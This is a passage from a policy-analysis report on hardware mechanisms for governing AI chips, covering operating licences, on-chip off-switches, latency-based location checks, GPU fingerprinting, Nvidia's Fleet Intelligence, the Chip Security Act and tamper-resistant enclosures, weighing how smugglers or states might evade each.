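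Licensing is a fairly similar engineering problem to Nvidia's mining restriction, though Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build. Nvidia had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas Petrie's firmware only has to count cycles and stop.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Nvidia restricted mining for its own commercial reasons, and it might have similar reasons to restrict some AI work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. But a licence on data-centre chips would inconvenience Nvidia's most valuable customers, so Nvidia would probably want something in return, such as access to markets that export controls now close.

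A consumer card also costs far less than a data-centre accelerator, so there is less to gain from unlocking one. A mining limit could work even if some miners got around it, because putting off most miners would leave more cards for gamers. A rule meant to stop a country from assembling ten thousand working accelerators has much less room for failure. The mining limit is therefore good evidence that a maker can sell deliberately restricted chips, but it is little help in judging whether a restriction would survive an attack by a state or a large smuggling network.

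### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches, proposed in September 2025, address the firmware version's main physical weakness, that an attacker has to defeat only one mechanism. The design uses thousands of security blocks, each of which might control, for example, some of the logic for adding numbers or routing data. It is mainly meant to resist a secret private project, with funding on the scale of $1 billion, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal.

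Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance. Each operation the block permits lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the circuitry it controls.

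The blocks stop the chip by default because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. An owner who cuts the chip off from the outside world only makes it stop sooner.

Reusing old licences has almost no chance of working if the numbers are truly random. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and each block uses two licences a day for five years. They would use about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

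Most of a block's 40,000 transistors are in the circuit that checks signatures, for which Petrie cites a compact design with about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

Using this space makes physical attempts to alter the circuits much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and has to disable all 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the attacker would ruin nearly every chip. Petrie proposes lowering the odds further by placing the security transistors right next to the ones they control, and points out that common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the smallest features on recent chips.

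An attacker might instead look for work the chip can do without sending data through any of the blocks. To prevent this, Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every route data can take.

Redundancy also creates a risk for honest owners, because any block that fails can spoil the chip's results. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop a fault every year. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects chip designers to limit this risk with methods they already use for other repeated components.

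### A flaw that all the blocks share

The 1 in 22,000 figure depends on the attacker having to succeed separately against each block. If a design error made the signature circuit accept a certain kind of invalid licence, the attacker could send the same invalid licence to every block, and having 10,000 blocks would give no extra protection. The attack would also work on every chip of that model, and the maker couldn't repair the circuit with a firmware update.

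Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones designed to withstand quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a permanent counter, in case the random number generator is predictable. Petrie also sketches a block with no cryptography, which holds 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each licence must reveal 50 of these bits, chosen at random.

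These alternatives also have weaknesses. The counter has to burn a record of each licence, and it relies on a voltage supply outside the block, which an attacker might disable. The secret bits run out, since 100 licences could expose up to half of them. But an attacker would need to defeat every kind of block involved in the work they want to do. The mixture would therefore help only if each route through the chip passed through more than one kind of block, because a flaw in a design that guarded a whole region alone would let an attacker use that region without a licence.

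More designs also mean more circuits to check for mistakes. Outsiders would have to trust the design, the manufacturing and the way the keys got into the chip. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

Ansari, drawing on experience with smart cards and payment terminals, doubts that the blocks have room for defences against power measurement and voltage disturbance. His doubt is relevant to all these designs, but defences against power measurement matter less for Petrie's main design than Ansari implies. Attackers measure power use mainly to discover secrets, and the block in that design stores only a public key, which is not secret. These defences do matter for blocks that hold secret keys, and voltage disturbance is a problem for every kind of block.

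If the extra defences made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 2 billion transistors, or 2.5% of an H100. A maker unwilling to use that much of the chip could include 2,000 of the larger blocks and stay at 0.5%. But the attacker who succeeds against 99.9% of blocks would then unlock about one chip in seven, instead of one in 22,000, unless each larger block was also harder to defeat. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the idea, but 0.5% of the chip may not be enough to provide the protection that Petrie describes. Only a working prototype could show how large the blocks need to be, and Ansari found none.

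With 10,000 blocks, each chip would have to send out 160 kilobytes of random-looking numbers for every round of licences. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes would fit a chip with fewer blocks.) A data centre operator that has disconnected its machines to protect secrets might reasonably worry that the numbers could conceal stolen data.

### Where software would be enough

A government may not need on-chip licences or off-switches for many chips. If the accelerators belong to a cloud company in a cooperative country, the company can suspend a customer's account or refuse to allocate more chips. Cloud companies already do this with ordinary software, which works because the customer doesn't control the machine. A hardware licence would add protection against the cloud company, but a regulator can already locate the company and inspect or fine it. Petrie agrees that direct physical control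 of data centres is the most straightforward way to govern compute.

The hardware also might not work as intended. Ansari quotes Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, who called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". A government that waited for it might neglect simpler measures that could start now.

Hardware controls have a clear advantage over ordinary software and cloud-company controls when the owner has control of the machine and wants to break the rule. Someone with a smuggled or stolen chip can delete any ordinary program that restricts it, and no cloud company controls their access to it. Short-lived licences would also let a regulator quickly stop large numbers of chips in an emergency, including chips whose location it didn't know.

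Petrie's 2024 design combines software and hardware. It would arrive as a software update but rely on keys and fuses already in the chip for its security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* counts such updates as hardware-enabled mechanisms for this reason. Petrie meant the firmware version to come first and to use the same licence format as later hardware, so that a regulator could set up its approval process without waiting for new chips. That order seems sensible for export control, but the case for moving on to embedded off-switches is much weaker for supervising domestic cloud companies.

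### Who could switch the chips off

A system that can stop a smuggler's chips can also stop everyone else's. Whoever holds the authorisation key could withhold licences from a rival company or a country it was in dispute with. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would eventually stop all the chips that depended on it. Cutting communications between the chips and the authoriser would also eventually stop them, until the connection was restored.

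A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and every chip that accepted the key could run without the regulator's permission. Petrie's remedies for loss and theft can conflict. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction but gives thieves more places to try. Licences that last several days leave time to restore a broken connection, but they also let a smuggled chip run for longer after the regulator has cut it off.

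One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve each licence. Petrie suggests that every regulator involved might have to sign, or perhaps two-thirds of them. This makes theft harder, but the number of signatures required also determines how easily the signers can stop the chips:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Signers who can stop all licences by refusing |
|---|---|---|
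| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

Requiring all nine signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one signer stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring six is a better compromise, as long as the signers are independent. If four of the nine are close allies, they could together stop every chip, and buyers in other countries would have little reason to feel safer.

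*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes mechanisms for AI accelerators with international governance in mind. According to Ansari, operating licences under the proposal would need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. He considers sovereignty the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states will not accept chips that a foreign power can turn off, and he sees shared approval as one way to answer that objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with its members' consent, but it can't shut them down remotely.

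Ansari rates control by several parties as speculative, since no prototype exists and nobody has settled who the signatories would be or what happens when one of them fails to respond. Shared control also suits a treaty better than it suits export controls. A treaty could give its members a say over one another's chips, which might make the off-switch tolerable. But the United States uses export controls to refuse chips to particular buyers on its own authority. It would lose that power if six of nine governments could license those buyers anyway, and if it kept a veto, buyers would still depend on Washington.

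Shared approval also has a gap when licensing is implemented in firmware. The firmware contains the regulators' public keys and is signed by the maker, so the maker could release a version that accepts different keys or ignores licences altogether, no matter how many governments must approve each licence. A thief with the maker's signing key, or a dishonest employee, could do the same.

Embedded off-switches avoid this problem because their public keys are part of the circuit, and no update can change them. But this also means that nobody can replace the keys if a matching private key is stolen, and the stolen key will work for as long as the chips do. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only one batch.

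## Can a chip prove where it is if its owner wants to deceive?

A licence doesn't show which country a chip is in. To find out, a regulator needs evidence that the owner can't easily fake.

GPS can usually fix a position to within 100 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and civilian GPS is unencrypted, so an owner can feed the receiver a false signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a demonstration of this that cost about $200. A chip could instead work out its position from nearby phone masts, wifi networks or its internet address, but somebody has faked that kind of evidence for less than $120. Brass and Aarne therefore favour timing how long the chip takes to answer a message, which is much less precise but harder to fake.

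### Timing a chip's reply

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server stops the clock, checks the signature, and works out how far the signal could have travelled in that time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and come back, the distance from the server to the chip, in kilometres, is at most

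200 × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

where both times are in milliseconds. If the reply takes 20 ms and the processing time is negligible, the chip is within 2,000 km of the server. If a second server also gets a quick reply, the chip must be in the area where the two circles overlap.

The processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. A cautious verifier would subtract only the shortest time any chip of that model could need. If it subtracted 5 ms and the owner found a way to sign in 1 ms, the calculated distance limit would be 400 km too small.

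The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km to cover about 7,500 km. Some methods allow for this by measuring typical delays between known places, and the best have a median error below 10 km when there are many well-placed servers. But an owner can change these delays, because they are not physical limits.

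### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An owner can easily make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies. In a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues, which IAPS cites, added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. But an owner can't make a reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could come from almost anywhere.

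Timing is therefore better for ruling out locations than for finding a chip. That may be enough for export controls, because a regulator could require each chip to answer a server quickly enough to rule out every restricted country, and treat any slower chip as unverified. An owner who added delay would then only attract suspicion.

IAPS illustrates this with a server in Osaka and measured internet delays. A chip in Tokyo would answer in about 9.3 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and rules out Shanghai, about 1,360 km away. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take about 48 ms, which would show only that the chip was within 4,848 km of Osaka. The regulator would then have a reason to investigate, but not proof that the chip was in China.

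The Shanghai owner could speed up the reply by renting a private fibre line, which avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that one strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is affordable for anyone with thousands of accelerators. But even in a straight cable, light would need 13.6 ms to travel from Shanghai to Osaka and back, so the owner still couldn't match the reply from Tokyo. A private line would therefore only deceive a verifier that relies on typical internet delays instead of the speed of light in fibre.

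Radio and laser links are a harder problem, because signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a reply from Shanghai could reach Osaka in about 9.1 ms, slightly sooner than the ordinary internet reply from Tokyo. If a verifier based its limit on this faster speed, no owner could beat it, but the Osaka server could no longer clear the chip in Tokyo, which would need a closer server. IAPS found in informal trials that this stricter limit might fail to clear chips whose owners were honest about their location more than half the time. It suggests keeping the fibre limit for now, because a radio or laser link would take far more effort than renting fibre, and converting the signal at each end would use up some of the time saved.

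### How many servers, and at what cost

The number of servers needed depends mainly on how close permitted places are to restricted ones. IAPS thinks several servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe would need more, roughly one for each large city or subregion. The total would be several dozen at most.

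Brass and Aarne estimate that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Their very tentative figures for each server are $1,500 to $3,000 upfront and $2,000 to $6,500 a year afterwards. At the top of those ranges, 50 servers would cost about $1.8 million over five years. That is more than their total, but about the price of 50 accelerators in the California smuggling case. Chipmakers would also have to add the function to their chips. Brass and Aarne think a firmware update could probably do this on existing Nvidia and AMD chips, which already have security modules.

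A chip's response time may not reliably show which side of a nearby border it is on. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdansk would have to answer a local server in less than 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. At that distance, a small error in the assumed processing time could change the result. A regulator might prefer to inspect data centres near such borders.

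The servers also need protection. If one quick reply counts as proof, an attacker who controlled one server could report false times for any number of chips. Requiring two servers to report quick replies would make this harder, but would mean building more servers. IAPS warns against placing servers where a hostile state could reach them, although servers inside a restricted country would help to locate chips there.

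### Decoys that answer for a missing chip

The timing of a reply shows how far away its sender is, but only the signature identifies the chip. If an owner copies a chip's secret key into a decoy machine, the decoy can stay in the permitted country and answer on time while the real chip works elsewhere. A decoy without the key would have to forward each message to the real chip and wait for the signature, and the extra travel time would reveal the distance.

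One small computer could hold thousands of copied keys, so the decoy itself would cost almost nothing. The verifier wouldn't notice two machines using the same key, because the owner would keep the real chip from answering.

Most of the cost of the attack is therefore in copying the keys. When every chip has its own key, the owner must copy one for each chip it wants to move, without ruining the chip, since the aim is to use it elsewhere. If copying each key takes laboratory work, it may well cost more than the owner gains from the chip. A flaw that let an owner read keys through software would be much more dangerous. TEE.fail extracted keys from server processors, but it doesn't establish what copying an accelerator's own key would cost.

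### Fingerprints in place of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, rather than by a key. A suitable program can turn these differences into a measurement called a fingerprint. A fingerprint would be harder to copy than a key, because the owner would have to reproduce the behaviour of a particular piece of silicon.

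Tee and Happel's program makes different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter by one. The number each part reads shows when it reached the counter, and the order varies from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into one long list of numbers, which serves as the chip's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The smaller the total, the more alike the fingerprints are.

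If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could record it and replay it. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that determines which threads take part in each race and how long they wait before starting. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, the verifier would send one of those seeds, check that the answer matched the recorded fingerprint, and never use that seed again. There must be too many possible seeds for the owner to try them all in advance. At 2.9 seconds a run, one chip would take about 395 years to work through the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed.

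In May 2026, Tee and Happel reported a test on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the maker's records and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the most similar record and repeated this for the different ways of dividing the runs.

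| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two runs per check, keeping the better match | 100.0% | 98.5% to 100.0% |

In a separate test of 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, which is what prevents replay.

These results are good for a first test, but it covered only 24 GPUs. If the true accuracy were at the bottom of the second interval, the method would misidentify 150 chips out of 10,000. A larger stock would also contain more pairs of similar chips. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip to maintain accuracy. Unlike in the test, the verifier would normally have the advantage of knowing which chip should be answering, so it could compare the reply with that chip's records alone.

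Collecting the records would also take time. At eight recordings per seed, as in the test, a maker would need about 12 hours per chip to record enough seeds for daily checks over five years, or less than two hours for weekly checks. Chips already sold have no such records, and creating those records would require the owners' cooperation.

### The timing problem

The fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, much longer than the signal travel times the verifier wants to measure. If the verifier did not subtract this time, the calculated limit on the chip's distance would be about 290,000 km, too large to rule out any place on Earth. The verifier therefore has to subtract the expected running time, and any error in that figure becomes an error in distance.

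If the owner makes the program run 1% faster, by rewriting it or by running the chip above its normal speed, the 29 ms saved is enough to hide the chip 2,900 km further away, roughly twice the distance from Shanghai to Osaka. A saving of 7% would hide a chip on the other side of the world. To keep the error below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%. An owner can also hide extra travel time within the natural variation in running time.

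A program that ran a hundred times faster would reduce the effect of a 1% saving to 29 km. But it would have less time to collect the measurements that distinguish one chip from another, and nobody has shown that such a short run would be accurate enough.

A decoy with a copy of the chip's key could defeat a location check that uses a quick signed reply to measure distance and a slow fingerprint to confirm identity. The decoy could sign the quick reply itself and forward the fingerprint request to the real chip abroad.

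Fingerprints might be more useful during an inspection. An inspector who disconnected a server from every network before running the program would know that the answer came from that machine, so a few milliseconds wouldn't matter. This would help expose decoy chips that an owner presents in place of missing ones.

Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as the chip ages, changes temperature, loses power or travels to another country. If the fingerprint drifts, the verifier must accept looser matches, which makes it easier for a decoy to pass. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes.

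Simulation is harder to rule out. An owner could run the fingerprinting program on a chip about 30,000 times a day and use the results to build a model that predicts its answers to new seeds. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the chip's internal design, so they can't prove this is impossible. They recommend repeated attempts to break the method, and suggest using many fingerprinting programs, some of which the owner has never seen. That would make a model of any one program less useful, but the maker would need to record separate fingerprints for each program before selling the chip.

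### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't respond to a location check if it is switched off, in a warehouse, broken or disconnected from the internet. Some honest owners disconnect their machines to protect secrets, but a smuggler can keep a chip offline to avoid the check without copying a key or faking a signal. The regulator therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond.

Suppose a regulator monitors a million chips, and at any time 2% of them don't respond to location checks for honest reasons. If smugglers have taken another 10,000, there are 30,000 silent chips, far too many to visit. But a third of them are missing, so an inspector who asked to see ten at random would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one that its owner couldn't produce. Without location checks, the inspector would have to sample about 400 chips from the whole stock for a similar chance. Location checks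 could therefore make inspections much more efficient even if smugglers can evade them by keeping chips silent, provided that the regulator has a reliable list of the chips and their owners.

The deadline for replying also matters. If chips have to reply once a month, ten thousand H100s that stopped replying just after one check could train a model past the European threshold at about the time they missed their first deadline. Having to pack, ship and reinstall the chips would make this difficult in practice. Daily replies would leave less time but produce many more false alarms from maintenance and network faults.

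A regulator could also renew a chip's licence only if the chip had recently answered a location check from a permitted place. A chip that didn't reply would eventually stop working, so smugglers would need to defeat either the licence check or the location check. Without this rule, a missed reply might lead investigators to the company that bought the chip, but the chip would keep working.

### Nvidia's location software

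In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of its GPUs. Customers install it themselves, and it reports data such as power use, temperature and errors to a service that Nvidia runs. The software can't change how a chip works. Nvidia added that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an internet address would allow.

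Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's release post, the software attests each GPU's firmware and configuration daily. Attestation is available only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but without this proof of identity, so a location estimate for them is easier to fake.

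Nvidia soon moved towards requiring some cloud providers to use the software. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

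Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than the 115,000 or more restricted Nvidia processors that US officials reportedly think smugglers have taken to China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that nobody outside Nvidia has checked the 100,000 figure, and that the company didn't announce a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for refusing.

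The requirement will probably work best on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with operations in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly install the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A front company that plans to disappear after one large order has much less reason to comply. Nvidia could still notice that the chips it had sold to such a company never appeared in the system, but it would have to compare the reports with its sales records and then act on the difference.

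Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A GPU in Malaysia will report the same location whether a local university or a Chinese company is renting it.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require similar checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The committee's version didn't require chipmakers to include location tracking or remote shutdown. It also let the commerce secretary waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness.

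Other accounts make the bill sound stricter. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says the bill "mandates location verification". In the passages that Rehman quotes, however, the Commerce Department must require some mechanism but can choose between timing signals, site audits and other methods. That freedom could make the rule easier to apply to chips from several makers. Makers would also have to pass on credible information about diverted chips.

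Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill in December 2026. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, reports that the act had changed very little, though negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress had not passed it.

Supporters argue that the existing controls let too many chips through. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points to the smuggling prosecutions and his committee's finding that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." IAPS argues on more commercial grounds that better tracking could reduce the need for licence requirements and bans covering entire countries. This might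 appeal to Rudometkin, who worries about new rules "vilifying an entire region" and delaying customers who have already passed background checks.

The chip industry's main objection is that tracking is untested and may not be feasible. That objection is less convincing now that Nvidia has begun to require tracking of some customers. But no one has publicly tested Nvidia's software against an owner who is trying to fake a chip's location. If a law only required chipmakers to install similar software, regulators could wrongly believe they know where chips are.

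By contrast, Rehman, who stresses that she isn't a legal expert, thinks the act is too lax. It allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement, and she would like it to move much faster.

The committee's version requires a mechanism when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would apparently need no mechanism until it next changed hands or crossed a border, and a smuggler would not report either event.

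## Can a chip be protected against an owner who opens it?

Licences, off-switches and location checks depend on keys and circuits inside the machine. An owner who opens it might copy the keys or rewire the circuits. Makers of security equipment for banks have worked on this problem for decades. Several proposals would adapt their methods to AI accelerators, which run much hotter and exchange far more data than that equipment.

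### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper-evident construction leaves traces that an inspector can find, tamper-resistant construction makes the inside harder to reach, and tamper-responsive construction detects an intrusion and reacts to it. Hardware security modules, sealed devices that store cryptographic keys, provide examples of each. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes the nShield Edge, which has an epoxy resin coating that makes the inner module hard to reach and a seal on the outer case that shows whether anyone has opened it. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes modules that lock when they detect a breach, until the appropriate authority clears the alarm or someone resets the module.

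The strongest modules combine several layers of protection. Ross Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* shows the IBM 4758, a leading model of the early 2000s, with metal shielding, a tamper-sensing mesh and a solid filling around its circuits. The 4758 was the first commercial product to pass an evaluation at the highest level of the US government's standard. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) count four devices on sale with the top rating and know of no publicly reported break of any of them. Researchers once extracted a key from the 4758 by attacking its software, which a better enclosure would not have prevented.

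Petrie and Aarne would accept tamper-evidence backed by inspections when the goal is to check how an owner has used its chips. For rules about future use, they want a chip that permanently disables itself before an attacker can bypass the mechanism. A lock like Thales' could serve this second goal only if the regulator alone could clear the alarm.

### A key made from the enclosure

A tamper-responsive device needs a battery to keep its sensors working when somebody unplugs it. If the battery runs down in a warehouse, the device must either erase its keys, which penalises an honest owner, or stop detecting tampering.

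A physical unclonable function needs no battery. It turns small, accidental manufacturing differences into a secret key. Tee and Happel's fingerprints use such differences inside a GPU, while this key comes from differences in the wall of the enclosure, for example in the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh.

At the factory, the device measures its mesh and computes a key from the result. It uses this key to encrypt its secrets, such as the one that signs its attestations, and then deletes the key. Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh again, computes the same key and decrypts the secrets. The key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. If somebody drills through the wall, the mesh changes, the next measurement gives a different key, and the device can no longer decrypt its secrets.

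Measurements also shift slightly with temperature and age, so the device has to correct small errors. Tolerating more error makes false alarms rarer but makes the device more likely to miss very careful damage.

According to Petrie and Aarne, the measurement may take seconds, so an attacker might tamper with a running device and finish before the next measurement. They suggest adding active sensors that respond within milliseconds. A fine probe might also read the key from the wires that carry it while the device is using it. The enclosure would have to keep a probe from reaching those wires without first destroying the mesh.

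Destroying the key must also leave the owner worse off. If a verifier expects signed reports, their absence will raise suspicion. But losing the key will stop the chip from running only if the key protects something the chip cannot work without. Petrie and Aarne suggest the firmware or the calibration data that tunes the chip. Firmware is a poor choice if every chip of one model uses the same version, because one leaked copy would then let all the damaged chips run again. Calibration data could be different for each chip, but somebody who obtained the maker's tuning procedure could recreate it. The protection would then add only the cost of retuning the chip to the attacker's expenses.

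### Reacting to an intrusion

Erasing the keys stops a damaged chip from signing false reports, but its owner may still be able to use it for computing. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe ways to disable the chip. A capacitor could store enough charge to burn out critical circuits, and a maker could add one to an existing design. Alternatively, the chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny gaps that a high voltage closes permanently. The chip would work only while the right ones remained open. Disabling it this way would be harder to undo but would require a new chip design. A more experimental option is a layer of material that heats up and destroys the circuits. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas presented research on destroying a GPU with commercially available products when a sensor detects tampering.

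*Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* explains that different sensors detect different attacks. For example, a light sensor may detect an open case but miss a change in voltage. Petrie and Aarne would spread many sensors through the enclosure and let each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't disable the whole system at one point. This makes false alarms more likely, which is expensive when the response destroys the chip.

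Suppose that each of three sensors raises a false alarm on 1% of accelerators a year and detects 90% of attacks, and that their errors are independent:

| When the device responds | Accelerators lost to false alarms, per 100,000 a year | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor raises an alarm | 2,970 | 99.9% |
| Any two agree | 30 | 97.2% |
| All three agree | 0.1 | 72.9% |

At $35,000 an accelerator, the first rule destroys about $104 million of hardware a year, and the second about $1 million. The second rule, which requires two sensors to agree, looks much better only because the example assumes that every sensor can detect every attack. If only the light sensor can detect a certain attack, a device that waits for a second alarm will never respond to it. Designers would need at least two sensors for each kind of attack, or a milder response to a single alarm, such as halting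 the chip until an inspector examines it.

### Detecting intrusions by radio

Meshes and light sensors usually protect a single chip or module, but radio could cover a whole server. One antenna inside the case sends a signal to another, and the device records how the signal changes as it bounces off the components. An object that enters the case alters the received signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tested this on a running 19-inch server for ten days and detected simulated attacks with thin needles.

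In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tried to make the method practical. They had a robot push a needle 0.3 mm thick through the lid of a working desktop computer at 250 points, to a depth of 20 mm. With a radio band 7 GHz wide, the system detected every insertion. But such a wide band could interfere with other users and break radio regulations. When they narrowed the band to 20 MHz, the system missed 77.2% of the insertions at one frequency.

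They then used a panel of 64 small reflectors to change the signal's path. Across 50 random settings of the panel, the system missed between 36% and 70% of insertions at that frequency, so its performance depends heavily on finding a good setting. The panel also helps against an attacker who transmits a fake signal to hide an intrusion, because random changes to the reflectors make the correct signal hard to predict.

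The experiment gives little evidence of how often false alarms would occur over years of use. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the largest disturbance they had measured without a needle, so none of those measurements could trigger a false alarm. If later readings vary in the same way, about 1 in 250 would exceed a threshold set from 250 readings. A device that checked once a minute would then raise nearly six false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more needles. Fans are a particular problem because their movement also changes the radio pattern.

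### The flexHEG design

A secure enclosure can protect any of the mechanisms described so far. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a small computer that can apply different rules over time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing this "guarantee processor" in an enclosure with one or more accelerators. The processor would sit between the accelerators and the outside world and could examine all instructions and data passing in either direction.

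The guarantee processor could report a conclusion without revealing the evidence. For example, it could certify that a company trained a model with less than a set amount of computation, while keeping the model, the data and the exact total secret. It could also enforce the limit by stopping the accelerator. A flexHEG rule could depend on what the chip does, whereas an ordinary operating licence only limits how long a chip runs.

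Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 of these accelerators, and a rule limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the run would reach the limit after about 290 days. The following steps come from Petrie and Aarne's more technical report.

The company first switches every accelerator off and on, which clears earlier work from memory. Each guarantee processor then creates a new identity for the session and sets its operation count to zero. The company declares which accelerators will exchange data, and the guarantee processors set up encrypted links between them. The processors could ask an outside authority to approve the arrangement, or look up one another's public keys in a stored list. An accelerator outside the group can't decrypt the traffic, so the company can't secretly add more accelerators.

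A company could cheat by importing a half-trained model disguised as training data, because the count would leave out the work that produced it. The guarantee processor therefore records a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters. An auditor could later confirm that the fingerprint belongs to genuine data, perhaps after examining a random part of it. Or the system could accept only data whose fingerprint an auditor or a public record had held for three months. The company could still stop each run at the limit and restart from the result, but it would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ operations, and the three-month waits between them would add up to more than two years.

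During training, each guarantee processor counts its own accelerator's operations, using the chip's counters, its instructions or its power use. It also repeats a small random sample of the calculations to check that the accelerator did what the company declared. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it could repeat one calculation in 192, a company that falsified 1,000 of them would have about a 99.5% chance of being caught at least once. This check works only if the guarantee processor reads the accelerator's memory correctly, and Petrie and Aarne accept that a sophisticated attacker might falsify what it reads.

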